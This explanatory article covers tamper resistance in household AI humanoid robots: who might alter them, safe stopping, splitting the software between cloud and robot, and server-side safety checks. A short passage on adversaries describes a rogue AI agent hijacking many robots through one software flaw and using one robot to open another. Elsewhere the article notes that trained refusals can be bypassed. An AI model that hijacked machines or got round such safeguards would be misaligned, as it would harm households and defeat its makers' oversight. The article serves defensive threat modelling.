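# Tamper-resistant AI robots: cloud-dependent software, on-board hardware and self-destructing chips

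## What is being protected, and from whom

Tamper resistance, in robotics, is a robot's ability to keep its safety limits working when somebody tries to alter, remove or bypass them. A limit might be a cap on how hard an arm can push, a list of rooms the robot may not enter, or a rule against carrying boiling water past a child. Most such limits are software, and anyone living with a home robot has physical access to the machine that runs it. Makers can keep part of the software on their own servers, so that the robot cannot work without those servers. They can lock the robot's internal computer so that it runs only approved programs, or fit chips that erase or destroy themselves when somebody opens them. They can also move some limits into a separate controller or the robot's body, where the main computer cannot override them.

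Tamper resistance became a practical concern for humanoids in private homes only recently. In April 2026, 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, announced full-scale production of its home humanoid NEO and said it planned to ship the first ones to customers that year (1X, 2026).

### One robot and one command

Imagine a household humanoid with the same size, strength, connectivity and price as 1X's NEO, but whose model for understanding speech and planning tasks runs on its maker's servers. It is a cloud-dependent robot, one that needs a remote server for some function. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a height of 5 feet 6 inches, a weight of 66 pounds (30 kg), the strength to lift 154 pounds, and connections over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* gives the price as $20,000. NEO itself depends less on the cloud, since 1X says that perception, reasoning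 and safety-critical functions run on its onboard computer.

When the owner asks for the tea in the kitchen, the robot's on-board computer (the processor that runs its local software) sends the microphone recording and a few camera images over the home Wi-Fi to the maker's servers. A large AI model there interprets the request and returns a plan: walk to the kitchen, find the mug, grasp it, and carry it back level. The on-board computer carries out the plan one step at a time. To grasp the mug, it runs a vision-language-action (VLA) model, an AI model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Each call to the VLA model produces an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot executes before the next call. The computer converts the chunk into target angles and sends them over a cable to the motor controllers, small circuit boards that regulate the current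 in each motor. The motors then bend the elbow and close the hand on the mug. Throughout, another program on the same computer keeps the robot upright.

Different people can reach different links of this chain. Anyone in the room can talk to the microphones, which also pick up sound from a television. Anyone with the owner's password can use the phone app, and the owner runs the Wi-Fi. The maker's staff run the servers, which can also be reached by hackers who break in and by any government that can give the maker orders. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on smartmania.cz, describes a 1X employee in the United States who sees through NEO's cameras and moves the robot with a VR headset, once the owner has scheduled the session and let the employee in. The owner can steer it the same way from anywhere in the world. The maker can reach the on-board computer through updates. Anyone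 else needs physical access to the robot and a screwdriver to reach that computer, the cables or the motor controllers.

In *SoK*, a survey of 89 studies of humanoid security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) divide the robot into seven layers, from the motors and frame up to the interface with people. They found that security problems cluster where one layer connects to the next. They also call humanoids "perimeter-less" because strangers in a hospital or shop can walk right up to one, whereas a factory arm usually has a fence around it. They scored the security of three existing humanoids, Pepper, the Unitree G1 EDU and Digit, on their own scale, and the results ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%.

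The motor controller in the robot's elbow receives the owner's request only as an angle, such as forty degrees. The angle is the same whether the robot is holding a mug above a table or above a sleeping baby. The information needed to judge a movement is therefore near the top of the chain from request to motor, where the maker has most control, while the power to move is at the bottom, where the owner has most control. Much of the difficulty of making robots tamper-resistant comes from this mismatch.

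### Secrets, integrity and behaviour

A maker who wants to protect a robot may want to protect its secrets, the integrity of its software, or its behaviour. Secrets are data that outsiders must not read. They include the cryptographic keys with which the robot proves its identity and, for many companies, the weights of its AI models, which are the billions of numbers that training produced and that a competitor would like to copy. Software integrity means that the programs on the robot are the ones the maker approved, with nothing changed or added. Behaviour is what the robot physically does, such as how fast its arm moves or whether its hand pours something onto a person.

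Engineers have well-developed tools for keeping secrets and protecting the integrity of software, but these tools don't guarantee safe behaviour. Suppose that nobody has ever read the imaginary robot's keys and that every program on it is genuine. If its owner connects a different computer to the motor controllers, the arm will follow that computer's commands. The keys are still secret and the approved software is still intact, but the computer that holds them no longer controls the motors.

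A robot can also behave wrongly with every original part in place. Genuine software acts on camera images, and a person can put something misleading in front of a camera. A maker can approve a faulty update, which will then pass every check of its origin. Some actions are harmful only because of where they happen. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas contrasts pouring hot water into a mug with pouring it onto somebody's hand. The joint angles might be nearly identical, and no check on the software's origin would distinguish the two actions.

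Conversely, a robot with motors too weak to hurt anyone directly stays fairly harmless even after an intruder has read every key and replaced every program, though it could still cause harm by turning on a stove.

Protecting secrets and integrity is still worthwhile because not every attacker can replace the robot's computer. A remote intruder, for example, can change what the arm does only through its software. So the value of a protection depends on who is attacking.

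### The adversaries

| Who | What they can reach | What they are after |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | The owner's account, the maker's servers, anything on the robot that answers over a network | Camera images, extortion, control of one robot or of thousands |
| Thief | The whole machine, but not the owner's account | Resale, private data, the model weights |
| Owner who wants the limits gone | The machine, the account and the home network, for years | A stronger grip, a forbidden task, freedom from a subscription |
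| Repairer | The open machine, spare parts, sometimes service tools | A working robot, perhaps with a part from another supplier |
| The maker, or a state that commands it | Updates, servers, remote control, the keys that approve software | Normally maintenance and training data; under orders, surveillance or sabotage |
| AI system acting as the intruder | At first, whatever a remote intruder can reach | Whatever its operator asked for, or an aim that nobody gave it |

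Repairers are hard to distinguish from hostile owners because both open the shell, unplug a board and fit another. Repair is also routine in a machine with this many moving parts. 1X rates NEO's drives at 2,000,000 cycles under normal load and 100,000 at three times that load, and lists a one-day service replacement for them. A robot that treated every open shell as an attack would fail at its first overhaul. To let repairers in and keep hostile owners out, someone has to vouch for the repairers, and in practice this is the maker.

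That gives the maker a lot of power, so the maker belongs on the list. Smartmania.cz reports that NEO's owner has to let the remote operator in, and that lights on the robot's head change colour during the session. These are sensible safeguards against a nosy employee, but they are weaker against the company itself, or a government with authority over it, because the company writes the software that enforces them.

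An AI system that breaks into robots has no physical access to them at first, so it starts with the same access as any other remote intruder. But it could try one flaw on a great many machines at once, which is why *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper on hijacked robots, lists a rogue AI agent alongside hostile states. If it gained control of a robot, it could, in principle, use that robot to open the shell of another.

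The hardest attacker to stop is an owner with unlimited time and spare robots. A remote intruder leaves traces in the maker's logs, and a theft victim can have the maker block the account, but an owner can disconnect the robot from every network and work undetected. An owner who ruins one robot while learning how its protection works can use what they learned on the next. Ten spare robots at $20,000 each cost $200,000, too much for most hobbyists but not for a rival company or a state. Anyone who finds a way past the protection can also sell it to owners who could never have found it themselves.

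How far one successful attack spreads depends on what the robots share. If every robot of the model holds the same key, called a fleet secret, an attacker who extracts it from one robot can use it to open all the others. If each robot holds its own key, called a device secret, the attacker has to repeat at least part of the work on every machine. A maker can make the first break harder and limit what the attacker gains from it, but no design makes a break impossible.

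Three terms describe how a device can deal with physical interference. A tamper-resistant device is hard to alter. A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that somebody altered it, for example by a broken seal. A tamper-responding device reacts to the interference, for example by erasing its keys. Seals work against a thief or a dishonest repairer, and they protect the buyer of a second-hand robot. Against a hostile owner, a seal helps only if the robot must report the seal's state to the maker before it can run, because otherwise the only person who would check the seal is the owner who broke it. Tamper resistance slows an attacker down, but an owner has plenty of time. Tamper response looks like the strongest of the three, but the designer must decide what the robot's body does when the keys are erased.

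### Why a legged robot cannot simply switch off

A safe stop leaves the robot in a state that endangers nobody. For most machinery this means cutting the power and letting the machine coast or brake to a standstill. In safety standards, immediate power removal is Stop Category 0. A controlled stop, in which the power stays on until the machine has halted, is Stop Category 1.

A humanoid without power falls over. Its weight sits high above two small feet, and the motors in its ankles, knees and hips must constantly correct its balance. The feet can push against the floor but cannot pull on it, so they can't stop the fall once the robot has tipped too far. 1X lists NEO's drives as 95% backdrivable, which means that an outside force turns the joints easily. This makes the arms gentler in a collision, but presumably also lets the knees fold when the power stops. A fall of this kind may already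 have happened in public. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its remote operator "apparently disconnected", though nobody seems to have confirmed the cause.

Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) call the problem the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. They put certified safety equipment around a Unitree G1: a light curtain, an emergency stop and a fail-safe controller that sends the stop command over a wireless link. They could assess that equipment by established methods, up to the moment the command left for the robot. After that, the stop depended on the robot's own balancing software, which runs on a computer with no safety rating, and no certified method covered this stage.

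Whether the robot can stop safely also depends on what it is doing when the command arrives. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define this as a probability. Let x be the robot's state (its posture and motion) when a fallback controller takes over. Then

V(x) is the probability that the robot reaches a stable standing pose within a set time without falling, making a forbidden collision or violating a joint limit on the way.

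A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at or above a threshold α that the designer picks. V(x) is specific to one fallback controller. Replacing that controller changes the set of stoppable states, so an owner who modifies the balancing software may also unintentionally change when the emergency stop works.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) argues that forcing a robot upright during a fast run, a sharp turn or a moment with both feet off the ground can be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way. Its stopping controller brought a simulated G1 to a stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states and failed from the other 6,500 or so. For a legged robot, a safe stop is therefore a stable stand where one is possible and a controlled fall where it isn't. Both need power and working software, so a tamper response that disables the on-board computer also prevents a safe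 stop.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, still a committee draft in mid-2026, covers robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not apply to household robots.

### Asimov's built-in laws

Before industrial robots existed, people already wanted limits that nobody could separate from the machine. In 1940 Isaac Asimov and the editor John W. Campbell drew up three laws for the robots in Asimov's stories. A robot must not hurt people or stand by while they come to harm; it must obey orders unless they break the first law; and it must preserve itself unless doing so breaks either of the other two. Asimov made the laws part of the architecture of the robots' "positronic brains". *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) reads the stories as thought experiments in engineering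 and cites Frude's point that a robot's circuitry physically prevents it from breaking its laws, whereas people can break the laws of their country.

In the first robot story Asimov went further and claimed that a robot would be what we now call tamper-responding: it would stop working altogether long before enough could go wrong to alter the First Law. Clarke points out that this would require a higher-level controller that detects any departure from the laws and reports it or immobilises the robot.

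Even in Asimov's fiction, the safeguards fail in familiar ways. In one story, officials obtain robots with half of the First Law missing, so that they may not injure a person but may let one come to harm. Such a robot could drop a weight over someone, confident of catching it, and then let it fall. In another, a human has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot serve it. The drinker dies, although nobody has altered either robot and neither knew that its action would cause harm. Asimov's stories avoid the problem of a hostile owner, because the manufacturer only leases its robots and takes old models back after 25 years at most.

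Real robots store their rules as data, unlike Asimov's positronic brain. NEO's cooking functions are off limits for now, smartmania.cz reports, and owners can mark rooms that the robot must stay out of. Such settings are values in a file on a server or a storage chip, and a technician can unplug the board that holds the chip. What a model learned in training is closer to Asimov's idea, because nobody can find and delete a line that forbids scalding people. But Clarke noted in 1994 that values scattered through a whole system are hard to correct when they turn out to be wrong. Learned values also give less protection than they seem to, because the complete set of weights is a file too. An owner who cannot edit the model can still load another one, and the motors will run on its commands.

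## Which software runs in the cloud and which must run on the robot

A maker can keep software on its own servers only if the robot can safely wait for the answer. A humanoid that needs help planning a chore can stand still for ten seconds without harm. One that has begun to tip has a fraction of a second to move its foot, and a reply from a data centre could easily come too late. The software that controls balance therefore has to run on the robot, even if the maker would prefer to keep it on its servers.

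### Three layers, three speeds

Balance and motor control are the lowest and fastest layer. Motor controllers typically adjust the current in each joint a thousand times a second or more, and the balancing program sends them new targets dozens to hundreds of times a second. A message to a data centre and back over home Wi-Fi takes tens of milliseconds (thousandths of a second) when the connection is good. But dropped connections rule out remote balancing, because a robot that loses its connection for half a second in mid-step may fall. Even for a VLA model that runs on the robot itself, Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends leaving balance and force control to separate low-level controllers.

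The VLA model, which generates the movements, works more slowly. Cameras usually deliver 24 to 60 images a second, and *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) treats ten model calls a second as acceptable and a hundred as high performance. A remote server can barely reach ten. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes a two-armed assembly robot whose VLA model runs on a graphics processor (GPU) in the cloud. At ten cycles a second, the model takes 70–80 ms of each 100 ms cycle, and handling the images locally with the camera makers' own software takes another 1.5–3 ms. That leaves roughly 17 to 28 ms for the trip to the server and back. With ROS, a common software framework for robots, local handling takes 6–18 ms, which leaves 2 ms for the network in the worst case.

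Task planning can tolerate far longer delays because the robot does it rarely. In *GT-VLA* (2026), a remote general-purpose model plans once per task and gives guidance once per skill, while smaller local models produce the movements in tens of milliseconds per call. In *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a two-armed robot using Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, an earlier Google planning model, took 41.9 seconds to perceive the scene, plan, schedule and check, and completed 73.3% of its runs. With OpenAI's o3, it took 91.4 seconds and completed 80.0%. With GPT-5.2, it took 34.6 seconds but completed only 5.0%, mostly because the model put actions in an illogical order or gave them inconsistent settings.

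*LocalNav* (2026) timed 475 queries to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large cloud model, for a robot finding its way to objects. The mean was 10.86 seconds and the median 9.5. Nearly all of that time must be the model's own computing, since a network round trip normally takes a small fraction of a second. A planner therefore gains little speed from being close to the robot, but it doesn't need a data centre to be fast either. In ten seconds, an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to ride on a four-legged robot, can write about 400 tokens (word fragments). *LocalNav* aimed for 200, because the same chip also had to map the surroundings and steer. A maker who keeps the planner remote does so because large models plan better or to keep control of the robot, not because speed requires it.

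### How a VLA model produces movements

Makers have a real choice about where to run the middle layer. π0, a widely used open VLA model from Physical Intelligence, illustrates the computation involved in one call. In the two-armed set-up that Jiang and colleagues analyse, an image encoder turns each of three camera pictures into 256 tokens, and the instruction adds about 32, for a total of about 800. A language model with two billion parameters processes these tokens. A smaller network of 300 million parameters then takes random numbers and refines them over ten steps into a chunk of 50 actions. Each action consists of 14 numbers that set the positions or speeds of the arms' joints.

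The robot can execute all or part of a chunk before the next call, and the number of actions it executes is called the execution horizon. A longer horizon makes the motion smoother and the calls less frequent, but it also makes the robot slower to react, because every action in a chunk is based on the same set of pictures.

Some other VLA models generate the whole chunk of actions in a single pass. Others generate it one token at a time, as a chatbot writes a sentence, and a few write a chain of reasoning first. These differences affect speed more than model size does.

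### The timing rule

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, measured which models are fast enough to run on a robot's own computer. If one call takes a time T and returns H actions, the computer spends T/H on each action. The model keeps up only if

T / H < the controller's time step.

The test case was LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm's controller executes 20 actions a second (20 Hz), so the limit is 50 ms per action.

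X-VLA takes 77 ms to return 30 actions, or 2.6 ms per action. It passes easily, because the robot takes 1.5 seconds to carry out those actions. VLA-0 takes 6.3 seconds to return 8 actions, or 787 ms per action. Its robot would move for 0.4 seconds and then wait nearly six seconds for the next eight actions. This estimate is generous to VLA-0, because the developers' own evaluation executes only the first of the eight actions before calling the model again.

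The benchmark covers 18 open models in 19 configurations, because one of them, MolmoAct2, can generate its actions in two ways. Xu and colleagues ran each on two computers suited to a robot: Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, the successor to the Orin, and an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. Every model received the same two camera images, robot state and instruction, and the team recorded the median of 20 to 100 timed calls after a warm-up. With all optional optimisations off, 10 of the 19 configurations kept up on the Jetson and 9 on the AMD machine. A selection of the Jetson results shows how chunk length and method combine:

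| Model | How it generates actions | Call time T | Actions H | T/H | Keeps up at 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Refines a whole chunk | 77 ms | 30 | 2.6 ms | Yes |
| GR00T N1.7 | Refines a whole chunk | 119 ms | 16 | 7.4 ms | Yes |
| π0.5 | Refines a whole chunk | 405 ms | 50 | 8.1 ms | Yes |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Whole chunk in one pass | 250 ms | 8 | 31.3 ms | Yes |
| MolmoAct2 (flow) | Refines a whole chunk | 553 ms | 10 | 55.3 ms | No |
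| DeepThinkVLA | Reasons, then acts | 2,396 ms | 10 | 240 ms | No |
| VLA-0 | One token at a time | 6,293 ms | 8 | 787 ms | No |

Across all the models in the table, parameter count explained only 9% of the variation in call time on the Jetson and 15% on the AMD machine. The largest model, OpenVLA-OFT, has 7.7 billion parameters and passes. VLA-0 has fewer than half as many but fails badly, because it generates 208 tokens per call and must run its whole language model once for each.

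Better software can fix some of these failures. It cut a π0.5 call on the Jetson from 318 to 44 ms (in a lighter set-up than the table's) and a GR00T N1.7 call from 119 to 46 ms, although the fastest version exists only for those two models and only on the Jetson. But 20 Hz is a lenient standard. At 50 actions a second, the limit would be 20 ms, and by Xu and colleagues' figures only eight configurations would meet it on the Jetson without optimisation.

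### Adding the network to the calculation

When the model runs on a server, each call includes the time the data takes to travel. Jiang and colleagues calculate the time for each transfer as the network's basic delay plus the data size divided by the bandwidth. Three uncompressed colour images of 224 by 224 pixels total about 0.45 megabytes. Sending them takes under 4 ms on the gigabit Ethernet in their example configuration. It takes about 360 ms on a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, though compression would shorten that greatly.

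Long chunks can keep the robot moving through even such delays. X-VLA's 30 actions last 1.5 seconds and the computing takes 77 ms. If the robot requested each new chunk as soon as it started the current one, the network could add another 1.4 seconds before the robot ran out of actions. But by the end of the new chunk, the robot would be acting on a picture almost three seconds old. That may be good enough for folding a towel that stays where it is, but not for reacting to a cat that jumps onto the table.

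So T/H measures whether the robot can keep moving, but is little help in judging whether it can respond. A maker who moves the VLA model to the cloud can usually keep the robot moving by using longer chunks, but this makes the robot worse at responding.

### Old plans, fresh pictures

Several groups have tried to avoid this trade-off by having a large remote model supply what changes slowly and a small local model react to what changes fast. The first VLA model in Google's robotics line worked this way. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a main model in the cloud, which responded in under 160 ms, and a small decoder on the robot that turned its output into movements. It took about 250 ms in total to get from a camera image to an action chunk.

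Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, designed a system for much worse connections. In their CloudEdgeVLA, the robot sends pictures to the cloud without waiting for a reply. The cloud model returns features, lists of numbers that summarise the task and roughly how far along it is. A small network on the robot combines the latest features to arrive with the current camera image. If the features are k steps old, the action at time t is

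action(t) = g( cloud features from t − k, local vision at t ),

where g is the small local network. In training, the team fed the cloud model both a current picture and an older one and required the correct current action in both cases. This pushed the cloud model towards information that stays valid for a while, such as which object to pick up, and left the exact position of the hand to local vision.

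On LIBERO without delay, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 91.7–97.9% of trials, depending on the group of tasks. With random delays of up to 40 steps (two seconds at 20 Hz), it succeeded in 63.8–78.0%. VLASH, another method for coping with delay, reached at most 6.4%, and ordinary VLA models at most 3.0%. On one group of tasks, with delays of up to ten steps, CloudEdgeVLA's success rate was 94.2% with both local vision and training on old pictures, 80.6% without local vision and 84.6% without the training on old pictures.

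Peng and colleagues also ran a small test on a real Franka arm. With one second of added delay, their system succeeded in eight of ten trials with a static scene and seven of ten with a moving one, while VLASH failed in all twenty. Ten trials are too few to distinguish a 70% success rate from a 90% one, but the difference between the two systems is unlikely to be due to chance.

*VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) switches between a remote vision-language-action (VLA) model and a small model on the robot. The robot calls the remote model for some chunks of actions, and the local model predicts the others from the current images, the joint positions and the robot's most recent actions. The local model has about 7.4 million parameters, roughly 1/400 the size of GR00T N1.7, one of the remote models tested. In four simulated pairings of model and benchmark, the robots made 45.3–77.3% fewer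 remote calls and kept 95.0–98.5% of the original success rate. The team selected the settings for these results from a range, so the results show what a well-tuned system can do.

The mixed system also made fewer remote calls on a real SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, in two simple jobs: putting a ping-pong ball in a bowl and a glue stick in a cup. Remote calls per success fell by 70.3% and 71.9%, with no measured loss of success, even when the objects started in positions not in the training data. In simulations with moving scenes, the mixed system's success rate was 11.0 and 15.5 percentage points higher than the remote model's alone on two tasks, because its local decisions came sooner.

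CloudEdgeVLA gives the maker more control than VLA-ULAP does. Its local network uses cloud features as an input to every action, so it can reuse old features for a second or two but cannot start a new task without the cloud. VLA-ULAP's local model needs no input from the remote one while it runs. Cao and colleagues trained it in a few minutes on a single GPU, from human demonstrations or from successful runs of the remote model. An owner who records what the robot sees and does while the service is working could, in principle, collect the same kind of training data. A model trained on those recordings would cover the recorded tasks and probably little else, but that may be enough for a robot that unloads the same dishwasher every evening.

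### The case for servers

*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons other than control to keep larger models on servers, even if small local models do well. First, a server GPU reached over the latest Wi-Fi standard responded up to about three times faster than a Jetson AGX Thor on the robot, including network time. Second, running the model on board shortens battery life by up to about 45%, according to a Microsoft study the paper cites. Third, robots can share a server. In the paper's largest test, one machine with four GPUs ran eight models for 64 robots and answered 98% of requests on time.

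The gains in speed and battery life have limits. The team held the Jetson to 70 watts, though Xu and colleagues list its range as 40 to 130 watts. Better software alone sped up π0.5 more than sevenfold on the same chip. The battery argument applies only to large models. VLA-ULAP's local predictor used 0.122 joules per call on a cheap Jetson Orin Nano, compared with 40.46 joules for GR00T N1.7 on a workstation GPU.

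The server's location matters more for tamper resistance. Adamopoulos and colleagues recommend putting it inside the factory. When they simulated a distant cloud instead, with 24 robots per model, the share of answers that arrived on time was 18.4% to 23.6% lower, depending on the GPU. But the factory owns the server on its premises, as a householder would own one at home, so the placement that performs best gives possession of the model to the person who might want to alter it. A maker that wants to keep control of the model has to accept the slower connection.

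### Google's family of three models

Many humanoids pair a planning model with a VLA model, an arrangement that SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) calls a dual-system architecture. Google's models of July 2026 follow this pattern and add a version for robots without a connection. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the three:

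- Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the planner. It talks to people, breaks a job of several minutes into steps and tracks progress.
- Gemini Robotics 2 is the larger VLA model. It controls a whole humanoid, including a hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving).
- Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA model that runs on the robot without a network.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), ER 2 builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's general-purpose models, and outputs only text, so it doesn't move the robot itself. A developer gives it a list of tools, such as a VLA model or a navigation program, and it selects which to call and when. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) say it can direct any VLA model and plans the next step while the robot carries out the current one. It can also refuse unsafe actions.

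Decisions that need timing more precise than about a second should stay out of the planner. In tests of finding the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, ER 2 was right 91.3% of the time, but its average error was 0.96 seconds. That error hardly matters when deciding when to move on to the next chore, but an extra second of pouring can overfill a cup, so the software that tilts the pot needs a faster signal from the robot's own sensors.

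On-Device 2 is the model that most limits what Google could withhold. Parada reports that it can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. After the largest amount of training in Google DeepMind's evaluation, it succeeded in 53.3% of trials on the SO-101, a research arm, and 75.6% on a robot from Dexmate, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for its predecessor. These rates are still too low for a finished household product. Google DeepMind says the model generalises poorly to tasks unlike those in its training and struggles with robots that have many joints. Whole-body control is outside its scope.

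Google can let any developer use ER 2 because the model stays on Google's servers. On-Device 2 must be stored on the robot, and Google gives it only to selected testers. A company that sells household robots with such a model on board can no longer choose who holds a copy. The larger Gemini Robotics 2 also goes only to early partners, and Parada does not say whether it runs partly in the cloud, as its 2025 predecessor did.

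### How much a maker can still withhold

An owner whose robot already has a local model for familiar, repetitive work, such as folding laundry, would lose little without a cloud connection. In a June 2025 chart, Google DeepMind (2025) reported a success rate of 0.8 for its larger robot model and about 0.68 for the first on-device version. Its current model card describes On-Device 2 as competitive with larger models on tasks similar to those in its training.

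A maker can withhold more when a job is long, vague or new. Tidying an unfamiliar room after a one-sentence request and coordinating several robots both take the kind of planning that large remote models do best. Skilled use of a many-jointed hand may also stay remote for now, given On-Device 2's weaknesses. But The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* points out that, by DeepMind's own figures, even the newest robots are slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks, so there is less to withhold here than the demonstrations suggest.

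A maker that cares more about control than performance could also keep most of the movement model remote, as CloudEdgeVLA does. On a good connection, this barely lowers the success rate. On a very bad one, CloudEdgeVLA's average success rate fell from about 96% to 73.5%, and during a complete outage the robot could do little more than finish its last movement and stand still. Customers may not accept that, and some makers already run more of the software on the robot. 1X, for example, runs NEO's perception and reasoning on board. Robot computers now have enough memory to make this easy. The Jetson AGX Thor has 128 gigabytes, while a typical VLA model needs about ten.

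A maker cannot withhold the robot's physical ability. Without its server, the imaginary household humanoid could no longer work out what "the tea in the kitchen" means, but it could still stand, walk and grip as hard as before. Its owner could get the missing plan from another model or steer the robot one movement at a time.

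## Enforcing safety limits from the cloud

A maker who runs the planner on a server can influence the robot each time it starts a new task. The server can refuse to answer, check the request first, issue a permission that expires, or send an order to stop. But these measures all depend on messages to and from a machine in somebody else's home, and whoever controls its on-board computer controls what it reports and how it acts on the server's messages.

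### Withholding the planner

The simplest measure is for the maker's server to refuse to answer. When the owner of the imaginary household robot asks for tea, the on-board computer signs the request with its device secret and sends it to the server, which looks up the robot and its account. If both are in good standing, the server runs the planner and returns a plan. Otherwise it returns nothing, and the robot stays where it is.

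To decide whether to serve a robot, the server needs to know only which robot is asking and whether the maker still wants to serve it. It doesn't need camera images or the robot's report of its own state, but the holder can falsify the robot's identity. The holder of a blocked robot could pass its requests through an unblocked one, and the maker might notice only that the second robot seemed to be doing the work of two. Remote attestation, a signed statement of what software the robot is running, can tie the identity to approved software, but only as long as the robot's hardware resists tampering by its holder.

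The effect of a robot maker withholding its planner depends on how easily the owner can find a substitute, and cheap planners are easy to find. Google offers Gemini Robotics ER 2 to any developer, and *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists its price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Good movement models are scarcer. Google announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026 and has so far given only partners access. The model runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, citing Ars Technica. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports Google's claim that the model's success rate is 30% to 100% higher than that of earlier versions, depending on the task, and reached 96% in a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, where a humanoid sorted metal brackets into trays. A robot that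 lost access to such a model would lose much of its manual skill as well as its ability to plan.

Withholding plans also affects only future ones. A plan is a short text that an owner can save and run again, for example to load the dishwasher.

### Checking requests and plans

The server can check each action before approving it. The robot sends the request with camera images and a report of where it is and what it is holding. The planner can either reject the request or propose a step, which a separate program can check against a set of rules before sending it to the robot. The robot carries out the step and sends new images, and the cycle repeats.

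These checks need far more information than a plain refusal does. To decide whether the robot may bring the kettle, the server needs data on whether the water is hot, which way the robot will walk and whether a child is in the way. Almost all of this data comes from the robot.

In April 2026, a *Science Robotics* paper by Alexander Robey and colleagues reported that the refusals developers train into AI models are an unreliable safeguard in robots. According to GRASP Lab's summary, a chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous whoever sends it, but a robot's safeguards have to take its surroundings into account. Robey and colleagues want developers to write explicit rules for the model (an "AI constitution"), put safety checks at several stages of the system, and train models on examples of safe and unsafe actions. Multiple checks matter because any model that judges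 context will sometimes be wrong, and one mistake should not be enough to hurt somebody.

*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026), by one of the paper's co-authors, goes further and calls for safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. It is much harder to persuade a robot to bypass these. But a fixed zone around every person would prevent the robot from handing its owner a cup of tea or helping an old man into his coat. A household robot probably needs both fixed limits loose enough to allow useful contact and context-aware checks on the actions those limits allow.

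A separate check can make a large difference, even when the planner already has the same rules. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tested this with a drone and a ground rover on search missions in 20 scenarios, eight of which contained a deliberate fault. Giving the planner a list of the robots' real skills raised the share of its steps that named a real skill from 51% to 96%. Without enforcement, planners still sent the robots 23% of the faulty steps and blocked none of the eight faulty missions. The researchers then kept the prompt the same and added a program that could block steps. No faulty steps reached the robots, and the program blocked all eight faulty missions without blocking any sound ones.

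Eight missions is a small sample, and a program that caught only 70% of faults would still catch eight in a row about 6% of the time. The faults were also of a kind that a program can look up, such as a skill the robot lacks or a step that doesn't fit its current state. They didn't include hazards that can't be checked against a list, such as a mug that is too hot for the person reaching for it.

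An ordinary program can enforce some safety limits by comparing two numbers, without a language model. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct humanoids, includes two such limits. The robot must halt when a person is within half a metre and stop when its battery falls below 15%. The paper still tests language models on these limits, on the grounds that a model that can't respect a plain distance can't be trusted with vaguer goals. The distance check should run on the robot, because the time a message takes to reach a server would delay the halt.

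Checks between steps are also less effective when the steps are long. *LEASH* (2026), which puts a shared safety policy and three safety gates around a robot's AI model, found that long skills run by a VLA model speed up the robot but are harder to supervise. If the server approves "unload the dishwasher" as one step, the robot may handle six knives before the next check, but if it approves each knife separately, the robot has to wait for the server each time.

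### What Google claims for ER 2

ER 2 is a useful test case because Google presents it as both planner and safety supervisor. Parada writes that it refuses unsafe actions and can also detect people nearby, call safety tools and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Hansen and Xu add that it halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

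Google published scores on two safety tests, which Utomo reproduces:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

ER 2 did much better than ER 1.6, but ER 1.6 was a weak baseline. Two general-purpose models also far outperformed it. On safety instructions, ER 2 was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. Its clearest advantage was in the proximity test, where it was still wrong 7% of the time.

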